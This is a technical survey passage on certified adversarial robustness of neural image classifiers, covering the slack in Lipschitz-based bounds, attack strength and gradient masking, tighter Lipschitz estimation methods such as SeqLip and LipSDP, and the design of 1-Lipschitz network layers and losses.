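With two classes and a single score, the log-loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where a negative margin means a wrong prediction. Its slope has size $p=1/(1+e^m)$, which is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. The slope is therefore close to its limit of 1 only on badly misclassified inputs. With more classes the limit is $\sqrt2$, and the slope comes close to it only if nearly all the probability goes to one wrong class.

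If a perturbation lowers the margin by $c$, the loss rises by exactly

$$\log\!\big(1+(e^{c}-1)\,p\big).$$

In proving their robustness bound, Barsbey and colleagues arrive at this expression and then replace $p$ with 1, which turns it into $c$. All the slack in step 5 comes from this replacement. When $p$ is small, the true increase is about $(e^c-1)\,p$, so if the network becomes more certain and $p$ falls tenfold, the bound becomes about ten times looser.

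For a worst-case drop in margin of 2, the bound on the increase in loss is always 2. The actual increase depends on the starting margin:

| Margin before the attack | Increase in loss | Slack factor | Prediction after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00029 | 6,900 | still right |
| 5 | 0.042 | 48 | still right |
| 3 | 0.26 | 7.6 | still right |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | now wrong |
| −5 | 1.99 | 1.003 | still wrong |

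A test set contains inputs from several of these rows. Suppose network A classifies 95 of 100 inputs correctly with a margin of 5 and the other 5 wrongly with a margin of −5. The average increase in loss is 0.139, so the slack factor is about 14. This is far below 45, the average of the individual slack factors, because the 5 misclassified inputs contribute 71% of the increase. The slack of step 5 on a test set therefore depends heavily on the few inputs the network already gets wrong.

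### Why loss and accuracy can rank networks differently

The attack on network A changes no prediction, so A's robustness gap in accuracy is zero. Network B also classifies all 100 inputs correctly, 90 with a margin of 10 and 10 with a margin of 1. The same margin drop of 2 flips the 10 predictions with a margin of 1, so B's accuracy gap is 10 points, but its loss rises by 0.100. Network A is more robust by accuracy and network B by loss, although the norm bound is the same for both.

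Rescaling the scores alone can also change the loss gap. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a network's stated probabilities match how often it is right, divides all scores by a constant. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this divides the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same number, so the certified radius does not change. The predictions and the perturbations needed to flip them also stay the same.

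Doubling all of network A's scores raises its loss gap from 0.139 to 0.202. For a single correctly classified input with a margin of 5 that drops by 2 in the worst case, multiplying the scores by 0.2, 1 or 2 gives slack factors of 3.2, 48 and about 1,650. Rescaling the scores can therefore make the bound on the loss gap look tight or loose without changing any classification.

This may partly explain why the bound can look tighter on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Chiron and colleagues found that a network with its constant held to 1 was underconfident, and that it was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85. Smaller margins put more inputs where the loss is steep, so step 5 loses little on those inputs.

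Accuracy can't fall below zero. In an experiment by Barsbey and colleagues, a vision transformer trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 11% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Once accuracy reaches zero, a larger budget can still raise the loss but can't widen the accuracy gap. For this reason, they tested normally trained networks at a quarter of the usual budget.

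They also report that their findings for fine-tuned transformers hold when they measure loss instead of accuracy. However, all six loss differences they list equal clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, for example 0.889 − 0.384 = 0.505. The row seems to repeat the accuracy gap, so it is not evidence that the two measures agree.

### What a weak attack adds to the ratio

How an attack falls short is easiest to see when PGD tries to maximize the change in the scores within a region where the network is linear. Roth and colleagues prove that PGD then works like the power method applied to the Jacobian, and that the two coincide when the steps are very large.

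Stopping early therefore gives too small a value. For the toy matrix with singular values 3 and 2, a perturbation that starts halfway between the two singular directions is stretched 2.55 times. The factor rises to 2.86 after one round of the power method and 2.97 after two, close to the maximum of 3. On a real network, a compressible one tested with a single image, Barsbey and colleagues saw PGD converge by the sixth step. An attack that used the network's scores but not its gradients needed about 200 steps to find the same kind of direction.

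More steps don't help under gradient masking, where damaging perturbations exist close to the input but the gradient of the loss is zero or points the wrong way. Rescaling the scores is enough to cause it. If we multiply the scores of a network with a margin of 5 by 25, the margin becomes 125, and the probability of the wrong class is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient of the log-loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network is as easy to fool as before, but the measured gap can drop to zero and the ratio of bound to measurement can become infinite.

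Other causes of masking include rounding the input before classification and adding randomness to the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Their adapted attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially.

AutoAttack addresses the problem of weak attacks by combining several different ones. One follows a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores, and another searches at random without gradients. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. If a network has a clean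 accuracy of 85% and its robust accuracy falls from a reported 60% to 50%, the gap between clean and robust accuracy grows from 25 to 35 points, a factor of 1.4.

Exact verification shows how much a good attack still misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each ReLU that could switch on or off within the perturbation budget by a variable that is either 0 or 1. A solver then searches all combinations for a misclassification, or proves that there is none. On a small convolutional MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained for certified robustness, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the error was about 1.9% on clean images and 4.1% under PGD. The exact worst-case error was 4.38%, while the earlier certificate had proved only that the worst-case error was at most 5.8%.

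The true gap in error was thus about 1.1 times the gap that PGD found, and the certified gap was about 1.6 times the true gap. Attacks may miss more on networks that weren't trained for certification, because that training tends to leave few units that can switch within the budget. Still, a well-designed attack seems to account for only a small part of the ratio between the certified gap and the attack's gap on small networks, though a badly designed attack can account for nearly all of it.

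### An illustrative slack budget

The table below combines all five steps for an invented network with two hidden layers and one output score, which separates MNIST digits into two classes. The attacker's perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.1. The network has the same test margins as network A and the same worst-case drop in margin of 2. Each row adds one source of slack to the row above it.

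| Quantity | Value | Factor | Basis for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap that the attack finds | 0.127 | | |
| True loss gap | 0.139 | 1.1 | The verified MNIST network, though its figure is for error |
| Loss slope of 1 everywhere (step 5) | 2.0 | 14 | The margins of network A |
| Budget converted to ℓ2 (step 1) | 2.5 | 1.25 | A gradient with Gaussian-like entries |
| Global constant at every input (step 4) | 7.5 | 3 | A guess |
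| Product of spectral norms (step 3) | 20 | 2.7 | The two-dimensional network of Khromov and Singh |
| Product of Frobenius norms (step 2) | 182 | 9 | A stable rank of 9 in both hidden layers |

The spectral bound is about 160 times the measured gap and the Frobenius bound is about 1,400 times, but neither number is a prediction. For a real binary MNIST network with two hidden layers, Barsbey and colleagues found that their bound was about ten times the measured loss gap. Their bound includes a correction for misaligned layers, and a different mix of margins alone could change the total severalfold.

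In this budget, the loss is the largest source of slack in the spectral bound. If we compare the bound with the true drop in margin instead of the loss, the ratio falls from 160 to 10. The conversion to ℓ2, the loss and the attack contribute a combined factor of about 20. Each enters only once, however deep the network is, but the slack from multiplying layers can grow with depth.

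## Tighter ways to estimate the Lipschitz constant

In the illustrative budget, the steps between the Frobenius product and the sensitivity near the data account for a factor of about 70. Better estimates of the Lipschitz constant can remove only this factor, not the looseness from converting ℓ∞ to ℓ2 or from the flatness of the loss.

All the estimates below start from the Jacobian formula, $W^KD^{K-1}(x)\cdots D^1(x)W^1$. Unlike the norm product, they use the limits on each unit's slope, and the local ones also determine which units can switch near a given input.

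### SeqLip: searching activation patterns between neighbouring layers

Scaman and Virmaux proposed SeqLip in 2018. It needs only the weight matrices, and it factors each one by singular value decomposition, $W^k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$. The columns of $V_k$ are the layer's input directions, the columns of $U_k$ are its output directions, and $\Sigma_k$ holds the stretch factors. The Jacobian then contains a piece $V_{k+1}^\top D^kU_k$ for each activation layer, which describes how well the activation pattern connects one layer's output directions to the next layer's input directions. SeqLip bounds each piece separately and multiplies the results:

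$$L\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{D^k}\big\|\tilde\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top D^kU_k\tilde\Sigma_k\big\|_2 .$$

For the first and last layers, $\tilde\Sigma_k = \Sigma_k$. Each inner layer appears in two factors, so for those layers $\tilde\Sigma_k = \Sigma_k^{1/2}$.

With one hidden layer, SeqLip has a single factor, the largest norm of $W^2D^1W^1$ over all on/off patterns. For the network that computes $|x|$, the slope is 1 or −1 with one unit on and 0 with both on, so SeqLip gives the exact constant of 1, while the norm product gives 2. In deeper networks, SeqLip removes slack from misalignment between neighbouring layers, but it maximizes each factor separately, so the perturbation and pattern that maximize one factor may be incompatible with those that maximize the next.

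An exhaustive search tries $2^n$ patterns for a layer of $n$ units, or about a million for 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a gradient ascent method called Greedy SeqLip. Its estimate was within 1% of the exhaustive result wherever they could check. However, gradient ascent can stop below the maximum, so the estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound.

SeqLip was tested on ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a grid search over the input plane closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant.

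| Weight layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search | SeqLip divided by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 144 |

SeqLip improved on the norm product by a factor of 1.5 at four layers and 7.8 at ten, but the slack it left grew much faster than that. On a ten-layer convolutional MNIST network, Greedy SeqLip lowered the estimate from 4.5 million to 820,000, while the steepest slope they found was 108. On AlexNet it lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million. (These AlexNet weights are not the ones behind the product of 793,000 from Szegedy and colleagues.)

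In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) compare Lipschitz bounds on networks whose exact constant they know. One network has six hidden layers and approximates $x^2$. Its true constant is 1.98, while the product of its layers' ℓ∞ operator norms is 2,049. An ℓ∞ version of SeqLip gives 49, and the path-norm gives 7. Pintore and Després's bound, which combines the path-norm with the averaging trick of Combettes and Pesquet, is exact for this network. It works only for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and its number of terms doubles with each hidden layer.

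They also drew 1,000 random networks with hidden layers of 10 and 6 units. On average, SeqLip was 33% of the norm product and their own bound was 29%. A joint search over all 65,536 activation patterns gave 14%, so more than half of the SeqLip estimate is slack for these networks.

### LipSDP: slope limits as a quadratic constraint

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the search over patterns with a convex optimization problem. It is related to the semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues but bounds the global ℓ2 constant.

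Take two inputs that differ by $a$. Let $u_i$ be the resulting difference in what hidden unit $i$ receives, and $z_i$ the difference in what it outputs. The slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so $z_i=s\,u_i$ for some $s$ in that range, and

$$z_i(u_i-z_i)=s(1-s)\,u_i^2\;\ge\;0 .$$

This inequality is called the slope restriction. The absolute value violates it, for example when $u_i=1$ and $z_i=-1$. LipSDP can therefore give different bounds for the two activations, while the norm product is the same for both.

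For one hidden layer, $u=W^1a$ and the output changes by $W^2z$. The goal is the smallest $t$ for which $\|W^2z\|^2\le t\|a\|^2$. Multiply each slope restriction by a number $\lambda_i\ge0$ and add them all to the left-hand side. Since the added terms are never negative for real pairs of inputs, it is enough to have

$$\|W^2z\|^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i z_i(u_i-z_i)\;\le\;t\,\|a\|^2\qquad\text{for all }a\text{ and }z .$$

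Both sides are quadratic in $a$ and $z$, so this is the same as requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-tI&(W^1)^\top T\\ T\,W^1&(W^2)^\top W^2-2T\end{pmatrix}\preceq0,\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n).$$

Luo and colleagues give the version for general slope limits and deeper networks. A solver searches for the multipliers that allow the smallest $t$, and the bound on $L$ is $\sqrt t$.

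For the network that computes $|x|$, setting both multipliers to 1 makes the left-hand side $2a(z_1-z_2)-(z_1-z_2)^2$, which is at most $a^2$. So $t=1$ works and LipSDP finds the exact constant. Syed and Hu show that the norm product corresponds to one admissible choice of multipliers, here $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=2$ with $t=4$, so LipSDP's optimum is never worse than the norm product.

Rescaling the units doesn't change the LipSDP bound when each unit has its own multiplier, so the bound already includes any improvement that diagonal rescaling could give. Using one multiplier per layer takes less computation but loses this property.

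The matrix in the inequality has a row for every hidden unit in the network, and solving the problem is slow. Xu and Sivaranjani timed several methods on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. They describe LipSDP's running time as exponential in depth, but in their timings at 60 units per layer it rose from 28 seconds at 10 layers to 417 seconds at 25, roughly in proportion to the cube of the depth. The time for the Combettes-Pesquet bound at 40 units per layer rose 36-fold between 15 and 20 layers, which is about a doubling with each added layer.

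The results for 25 layers of 60 units were:

| Method | Bound on $L$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 106,596 | not reported |
| Closed-form layer-by-layer bound (ECLipsE-Fast) | 270 | 0.05 seconds |
| *ECLipsE* | 34 | 44 seconds |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 31 | 186 seconds |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 7.9 | 417 seconds |

The LipSDP bound is about 13,000 times smaller than the norm product, or 1.5 times per activation layer. In random Gaussian networks, misalignment alone makes the norm product too large by nearly a factor of 2 per layer, so the LipSDP bound is probably still far above the true constant. The norm product is about 3,100 times the *ECLipsE* bound in this network, although the same authors reported a ratio of only 2.0 for 100 random layers in 2024. They may have generated the two sets of networks differently. Neither ratio is a good guide to trained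 networks, where the gains so far are much smaller, such as a factor of 1.5 on the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues.

### Layer-by-layer versions

*ECLipsE* splits LipSDP's large problem into a chain of small ones. It processes the layers in order and keeps a matrix $M_k$ that summarizes all the layers before layer $k$. At each layer, it solves a small semidefinite program that involves only the weights of two neighbouring layers, then updates the summary. Its running time therefore grows only linearly with depth. At 60 units per layer, it took 6 seconds for 5 layers and 44 seconds for 25. Its bound in the table is about four times LipSDP's because it fixes each layer's multipliers without accounting for any layer beyond the next.

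The closed-form versions need no solver. They start with $M_1=I$ and repeat two steps for each hidden layer:

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{c}{\|W^kM_k^{-1}W^{k\top}\|_2}\,I,\qquad M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW^kM_k^{-1}W^{k\top}\Lambda_k .$$

The bound on $L$ is the square root of $\|W^KM_K^{-1}W^{K\top}\|_2$. ECLipsE-Fast uses $c=1$. For $|x|$, the recursion gives a bound of $\sqrt{2/c}$, which is 1.41 at $c=1$ and approaches the exact value of 1 as $c$ approaches 2.

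Syed and Hu found that any $c$ between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound. On three-layer MNIST networks, $c=1.3$ gave tighter bounds than $c=1$, but on deep random networks it gave looser ones. They also derived versions that replace the spectral norm with row sums of absolute values, which are faster to compute. One of these gave the tightest bound on a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, 67.6 against 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast. No version was best everywhere, but since each bound is valid, a designer can compute all of them and keep the smallest.

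### Why bounds without biases stay loose

SeqLip, LipSDP, *ECLipsE* and the closed-form bounds use only the weights, so none of them can be lower than the largest Lipschitz constant the network could have under any choice of biases.

A function from Pintore and Després illustrates this. On the interval from 0 to 1, the hat function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, with slopes of 2 and −2. One way to write it is

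$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2).$$

The second unit turns on only after the first, so the slope is 2 and then $2-4=-2$. The true constant is 2. Changing only the biases gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x)$, where the second unit is on by itself between 0 and 1 and the slope there is −4. Any bound from the weights alone must therefore be at least 4. SeqLip and LipSDP both give exactly 4, so they are as good as such a bound can be, and still twice too high. (The norm product is 6.3.)

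The factor compounds with depth. Composing ten copies of the hat function gives a true constant of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. With other biases, the same weights can reach $4^{10}$, about a million, so any upper bound that ignores the biases must be at least that large.

The same function can also be written as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$. The two units have opposite input weights, so their slopes cancel when both are on, and no choice of biases gives a slope above 2. Pintore and Després used both forms in their networks for $x^2$. With the second form, their bound was exact at every depth. With the first, it grew linearly with depth and all the other bounds grew exponentially, while the true constant stayed below 2.

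### Local estimates

Biases can tighten the estimate when the inputs are restricted to a known region. Suppose the inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance $r$ of a point $x_0$. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ then receives a value between $w\cdot x_0+b-r\|w\|_2$ and $w\cdot x_0+b+r\|w\|_2$. If this interval is entirely positive, the unit is on throughout the neighbourhood, and if it is entirely negative, the unit is off. Only units whose interval contains zero could be either on or off. Bound propagation uses the intervals at one layer to compute those at the next.

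Luo and colleagues describe one such method, Fast-Lip, which Weng and co-authors published in 2018. For a network with one hidden layer, it bounds each entry of the gradient. It starts with the fixed contribution of the units that are always on, adds either all the positive or all the negative contributions of the undecided units, and keeps whichever total is larger in absolute value. For the hat function within 0.1 of $x=0.5$, the first unit is always on and contributes 2, while the second is undecided and contributes 0 or −4. The slope is therefore between −2 and 2, and the bound of 2 is exact. Within a distance of 1, both units are undecided and the bound returns to 4.

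The method takes little more computation than running the network, but it treats undecided units as if they could switch independently. In deep networks, the intervals also widen from layer to layer, so later layers have more undecided units.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines the intervals with the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. Before processing a layer, it uses the summary matrix to bound how fast each unit's input can change with $x$. Multiplying this bound by the radius gives the unit's interval, which narrows the slope limits in the next small semidefinite program. The slope is 1 for units that are always on and 0 for units that are always off. If every unit in a layer is one or the other, the method merges the layer with the next one as a linear map.

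Xu and Sivaranjani tested it on a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units, whose slope for negative inputs is 0.01 instead of 0. The norm product was $3.1\times10^{10}$, and the Jacobian norm at the centre point was 0.0015.

| Radius of the neighbourhood | Most accurate version | Closed-form version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 million | 21 million |
| 1 | 940,000 | 18 million |
| 1/5 | 85,000 | 12 million |
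| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 2.7 million |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 600,000 |

As the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, the bound from the most accurate version drops by seven orders of magnitude, presumably because nearly all units then stay either on or off throughout the region, making the network almost linear. The bound from the closed-form version never gets close to the Jacobian norm. That version avoids the solver by widening each unit's slope limits until one of them is 0, so it treats a unit that is always on as if it could switch off.

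### Exact computation

The remaining slack comes from undecided units, and exact methods remove it by working through those units' possible states. These methods need the weights, the biases and a bounded region of inputs.

LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses mixed-integer programming, as Tjeng and colleagues did for exact verification. The solver searches for the largest gradient norm that any input in the region can produce, rather than for a misclassification. According to Luo and colleagues, LipMIP is exact for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

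LipBaB (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses branch and bound. It starts with an interval bound for the whole region and splits the region wherever the bound is too loose. For the hat function on inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, the interval bound is 4. Splitting at 0.5, where the second unit switches, gives a slope between 0 and 2 in the left half and exactly −2 in the right half, so one split proves that the constant is 2. In a larger network, the search can stop at any time and report the highest bound among the remaining pieces, which is valid but not exact.

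In the worst case, the work doubles with each undecided unit. Sixty undecided units give about $10^{18}$ patterns, so having a small region or few undecided units matters more than the network's total size. For networks with at most about five inputs, a grid search like the one in Scaman and Virmaux's tests is a simple alternative, though it gives only a lower bound.

### Network sizes in 2026

The table lists the largest networks in the tests described in this section. The times are from Xu and Sivaranjani's laptop unless otherwise noted.

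| Method | Uses biases | Size reached | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | no | any network with a finite product | very fast |
| SeqLip, exhaustive | no | 20 units per layer | over 10 minutes at 20 units on the laptop |
| SeqLip, greedy | no | AlexNet | not a guaranteed bound |
| LipSDP, whole network | no | 25 layers of 60 units | 7 minutes |
| LipSDP, split into blocks | no | 70 layers of 120 units | 27 minutes on three cores |
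| *ECLipsE* | no | 70 layers of 120 units | 13 minutes |
| Closed-form bounds | no | 100 layers of 160 units (Syed and Hu) | under a second for 70 layers of 120 units |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | yes | 70 layers of 120 units | 24 minutes |
| Mixed-integer programming, branch and bound | yes | a few dozen undecided units in the worst case | exponential |

Splitting LipSDP into blocks of ten layers means multiplying the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the slack from step 3. All the semidefinite and closed-form results in the table are for fully connected networks. For an image classifier such as ResNet50, the norm product remains the practical choice, though it may be loose by 40 orders of magnitude.

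### What a tighter estimate adds on MNIST

Xu and Sivaranjani also trained two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% test accuracy. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. For each network, they plotted the mean local Lipschitz estimate at 20 points against the radius, along with the failure rate on the test set under PGD with an ℓ2 budget equal to that radius.

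| Radius | Estimate, ordinary | Estimate, penalized | Failure rate, ordinary | Failure rate, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |

The penalized network has the lower estimate and the lower failure rate at every radius. With only two networks, this is weak evidence, because the orders could easily match by chance. The sizes of the differences don't match. At 1/256 the estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, while the failure rates are almost the same, and most of the failures are probably images that the networks misclassify without any attack. At 1/2 the estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 and the failure rates by a factor of 2.3.

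The paper calculates certified radii for the penalized network, whose norm product is 236.4. A local estimate is valid only inside its neighbourhood, so the certified radius is the smaller of the neighbourhood's radius and margin$/(\sqrt2L)$. The paper tries eight neighbourhoods per point and keeps the largest certified radius. The mean certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.0020 obtained from the norm product.

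Most of this improvement comes from a tighter global bound rather than from local information. At a radius of 1/2, the estimate is the same at all 20 points, so it is in effect a global bound, and it is already 3.9 times lower than the norm product. Smaller neighbourhoods lower it by only a further factor of about 1.6.

A perturbation of length 0.0122 is about the same as changing one pixel by three steps on the 256-level scale. PGD fails to fool this network on more than 95% of test images even with perturbations of length up to 0.5, about 40 times as large. The comparison is rough, because PGD can miss perturbations that would fool the network and it isn't clear that the 20 points are test images. The paper calls them test points in one place but says in another that they were sampled from the valid input region. If they are random pixel patterns, their margins may be unusually small.

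The margins implied by the published radii average about 0.67, but one point has a margin of only 0.014. Tightening the estimate there raised the certified radius 32-fold, more than at any other point, from 0.00004 to 0.0013, which is still the smallest of the 20. Even if the local constant were 1, this margin would certify a radius of only 0.01.

A tighter Lipschitz estimate can only bring the certified radius closer to the distance at which the prediction changes. The trained weights determine that distance, so increasing it requires different weights, with larger margins relative to the network's slope.

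## Training networks so that the bound is tight

Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its margin of about 0.34 certifies a radius of 0.24.

The second classifier is a 1-Lipschitz network. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the constants is also at most 1. This bound is valid but can be loose, since a network whose layers all shrink their inputs satisfies it too. Training under the limit tightens it. Ordinary training doesn't penalize norm that the network doesn't use, so the product can grow far beyond the true slope. Under a fixed limit, a network can reach large margins only by using most of the slope the limit allows. In support,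 *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites evidence that several kinds of layer that permit singular values well below 1 become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

### Layers that cannot stretch

A matrix whose singular values are all at most 1 never increases distances. If they all equal 1, the matrix is orthogonal and preserves every distance, so multiplying the norms of such layers does not loosen the bound.

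The simplest way to make weight matrices nearly orthogonal is to add a penalty to the loss. Cisse and colleagues train their Parseval networks with a multiple of $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which is zero only when $W$ has orthonormal columns. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty turns each singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Only a few such steps are practical per weight update, so the weights stay close to orthogonal but the limit on the spectral norm isn't strict.

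Most later designs train a free matrix $\theta$ and calculate the weights from it with a formula that guarantees the limit:

| Construction | Weights | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ | largest is 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$, with $D_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert\theta^\top\theta\rvert_{ij}$ | at most 1 |
| Cayley transform | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$, with $A=\theta-\theta^\top$ | all 1 |
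| Polar factor (LOT) | $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$ | all 1 |
| Block reflector (BRO) | $I-2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | all 1 |

The toy matrix from the first section, with singular values 3 and 2, shows how they differ. Spectral normalization turns these values into 1 and 0.67, and AOL turns them into 1 and 0.72. The polar factor is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

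with both singular values equal to 1. The block reflector gives the same matrix from just two free numbers, $\theta=(1,-2)^\top$. The difference grows with depth. Ten copies of the spectrally normalized layer shrink a perturbation along $(2,1)$ to 1.7% of its length, while ten orthogonal layers leave its length unchanged. A margin that depends on that direction shrinks in the same proportion, although the bound is 1 in both cases.

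Convex potential layers (CPL) build the activation into the formula:

$$h\;\mapsto\;h-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Consider the residual layer $x \mapsto x-\tfrac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$. The usual rule for residual blocks, which adds 1 to the Lipschitz constant of the added term, gives a bound of 3. The layer's Jacobian is $I-\tfrac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}WDW^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the ReLU slopes. The eigenvalues of $WDW^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so the Jacobian's lie between −1 and 1, and the true constant is at most 1. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) replace $\|W\|_2^2$ with a separate scale for each hidden unit, which is less conservative when the columns of $W$ have different lengths.

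Sandwich layers satisfy the LipSDP condition for any choice of free parameters. Their Jacobian has the form $J=2A^\top DB$ with $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$. If $S=A^\top DA$, then $JJ^\top$ is at most $4S-4S^2$. Since $4s(1-s)$ never exceeds 1, the spectral norm of $J$ is at most 1, whereas the norm product of the same layer can be as high as 2.

LipNeXt enforces orthogonality in the optimizer. The weight matrices start orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by the exponential of a matrix that changes sign when transposed. Such an exponential is always orthogonal, so the weights stay orthogonal. Because the learning rate is small, a few terms of the series approximate the exponential accurately, and a singular value decomposition once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

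Convolutions are harder because designers apply most of the formulas in the table separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform, which takes much more computation. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and does all other mixing with orthogonal matrices.

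A bound that is correct in theory can fail when it is implemented. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that the iterative method behind LOT sometimes converges to a matrix that isn't orthogonal, even after 50 iterations. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable errors in a widely used certifier. One model had certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

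### ReLU under a norm limit

Huster and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can't compute $|x|$ with a norm product of 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019), Anil, Lucas and Grosse identified a more general cause: ReLU shrinks gradients.

A ReLU network cannot represent $|x|$ if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. A small change in $x$ must change the output by the same amount, and since no layer can lengthen the change, no layer may shorten it either. A ReLU layer shortens the change whenever it reaches a unit that is off, so every unit it reaches must be on. The first weight matrix sends every change in $x$ along the same vector, so the change reaches the same units for positive and negative $x$. The first hidden layer is therefore linear in $x$, up to a constant. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network must be a straight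 line, which $|x|$ is not.

The loss reduces the certified radius. Take a classifier that separates inputs with $|x|>1$ from the rest, using the score $|x|-1$. At $x=3$ the score and the distance to the boundary are both 2, so a 1-Lipschitz network that computes this score certifies the exact distance. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and a norm product of 1 can compute at most half this score, so it certifies a radius of 1 there.

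Sorting activations remove the problem. GroupSort splits a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it replaces $(a,b)$ with $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Sorting only permutes the values, so at almost every input it preserves the length of any sufficiently small change. A network can then compute the absolute value with two weight matrices of norm 1. It maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorts the pair, and multiplies by $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ to get $|x|$.

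Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses ℓ∞ norms on the weights and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm most certificates use. It is not known whether the result extends to functions with several outputs.

A layer with a residual connection can use ReLU and still have a tight bound. With $W=1$ and no bias, a convex potential layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. LipNeXt uses a simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. When it takes the absolute value of half the channels, this activation equals MaxMin up to a rotation.

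### Margin losses with an offset and a temperature

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny certificates, because its certified radius is its margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Training therefore has to enlarge margins. A common loss is

$$\ell(x,y)=-\tau\,\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x)-\xi e_y}{\tau}\right)_{\!y},$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The offset $\xi$ lowers the correct score during training, so the loss treats an example as wrong until its margin exceeds $\xi$. To aim for a radius of $\delta$, a typical choice is $\sqrt2L\delta$.

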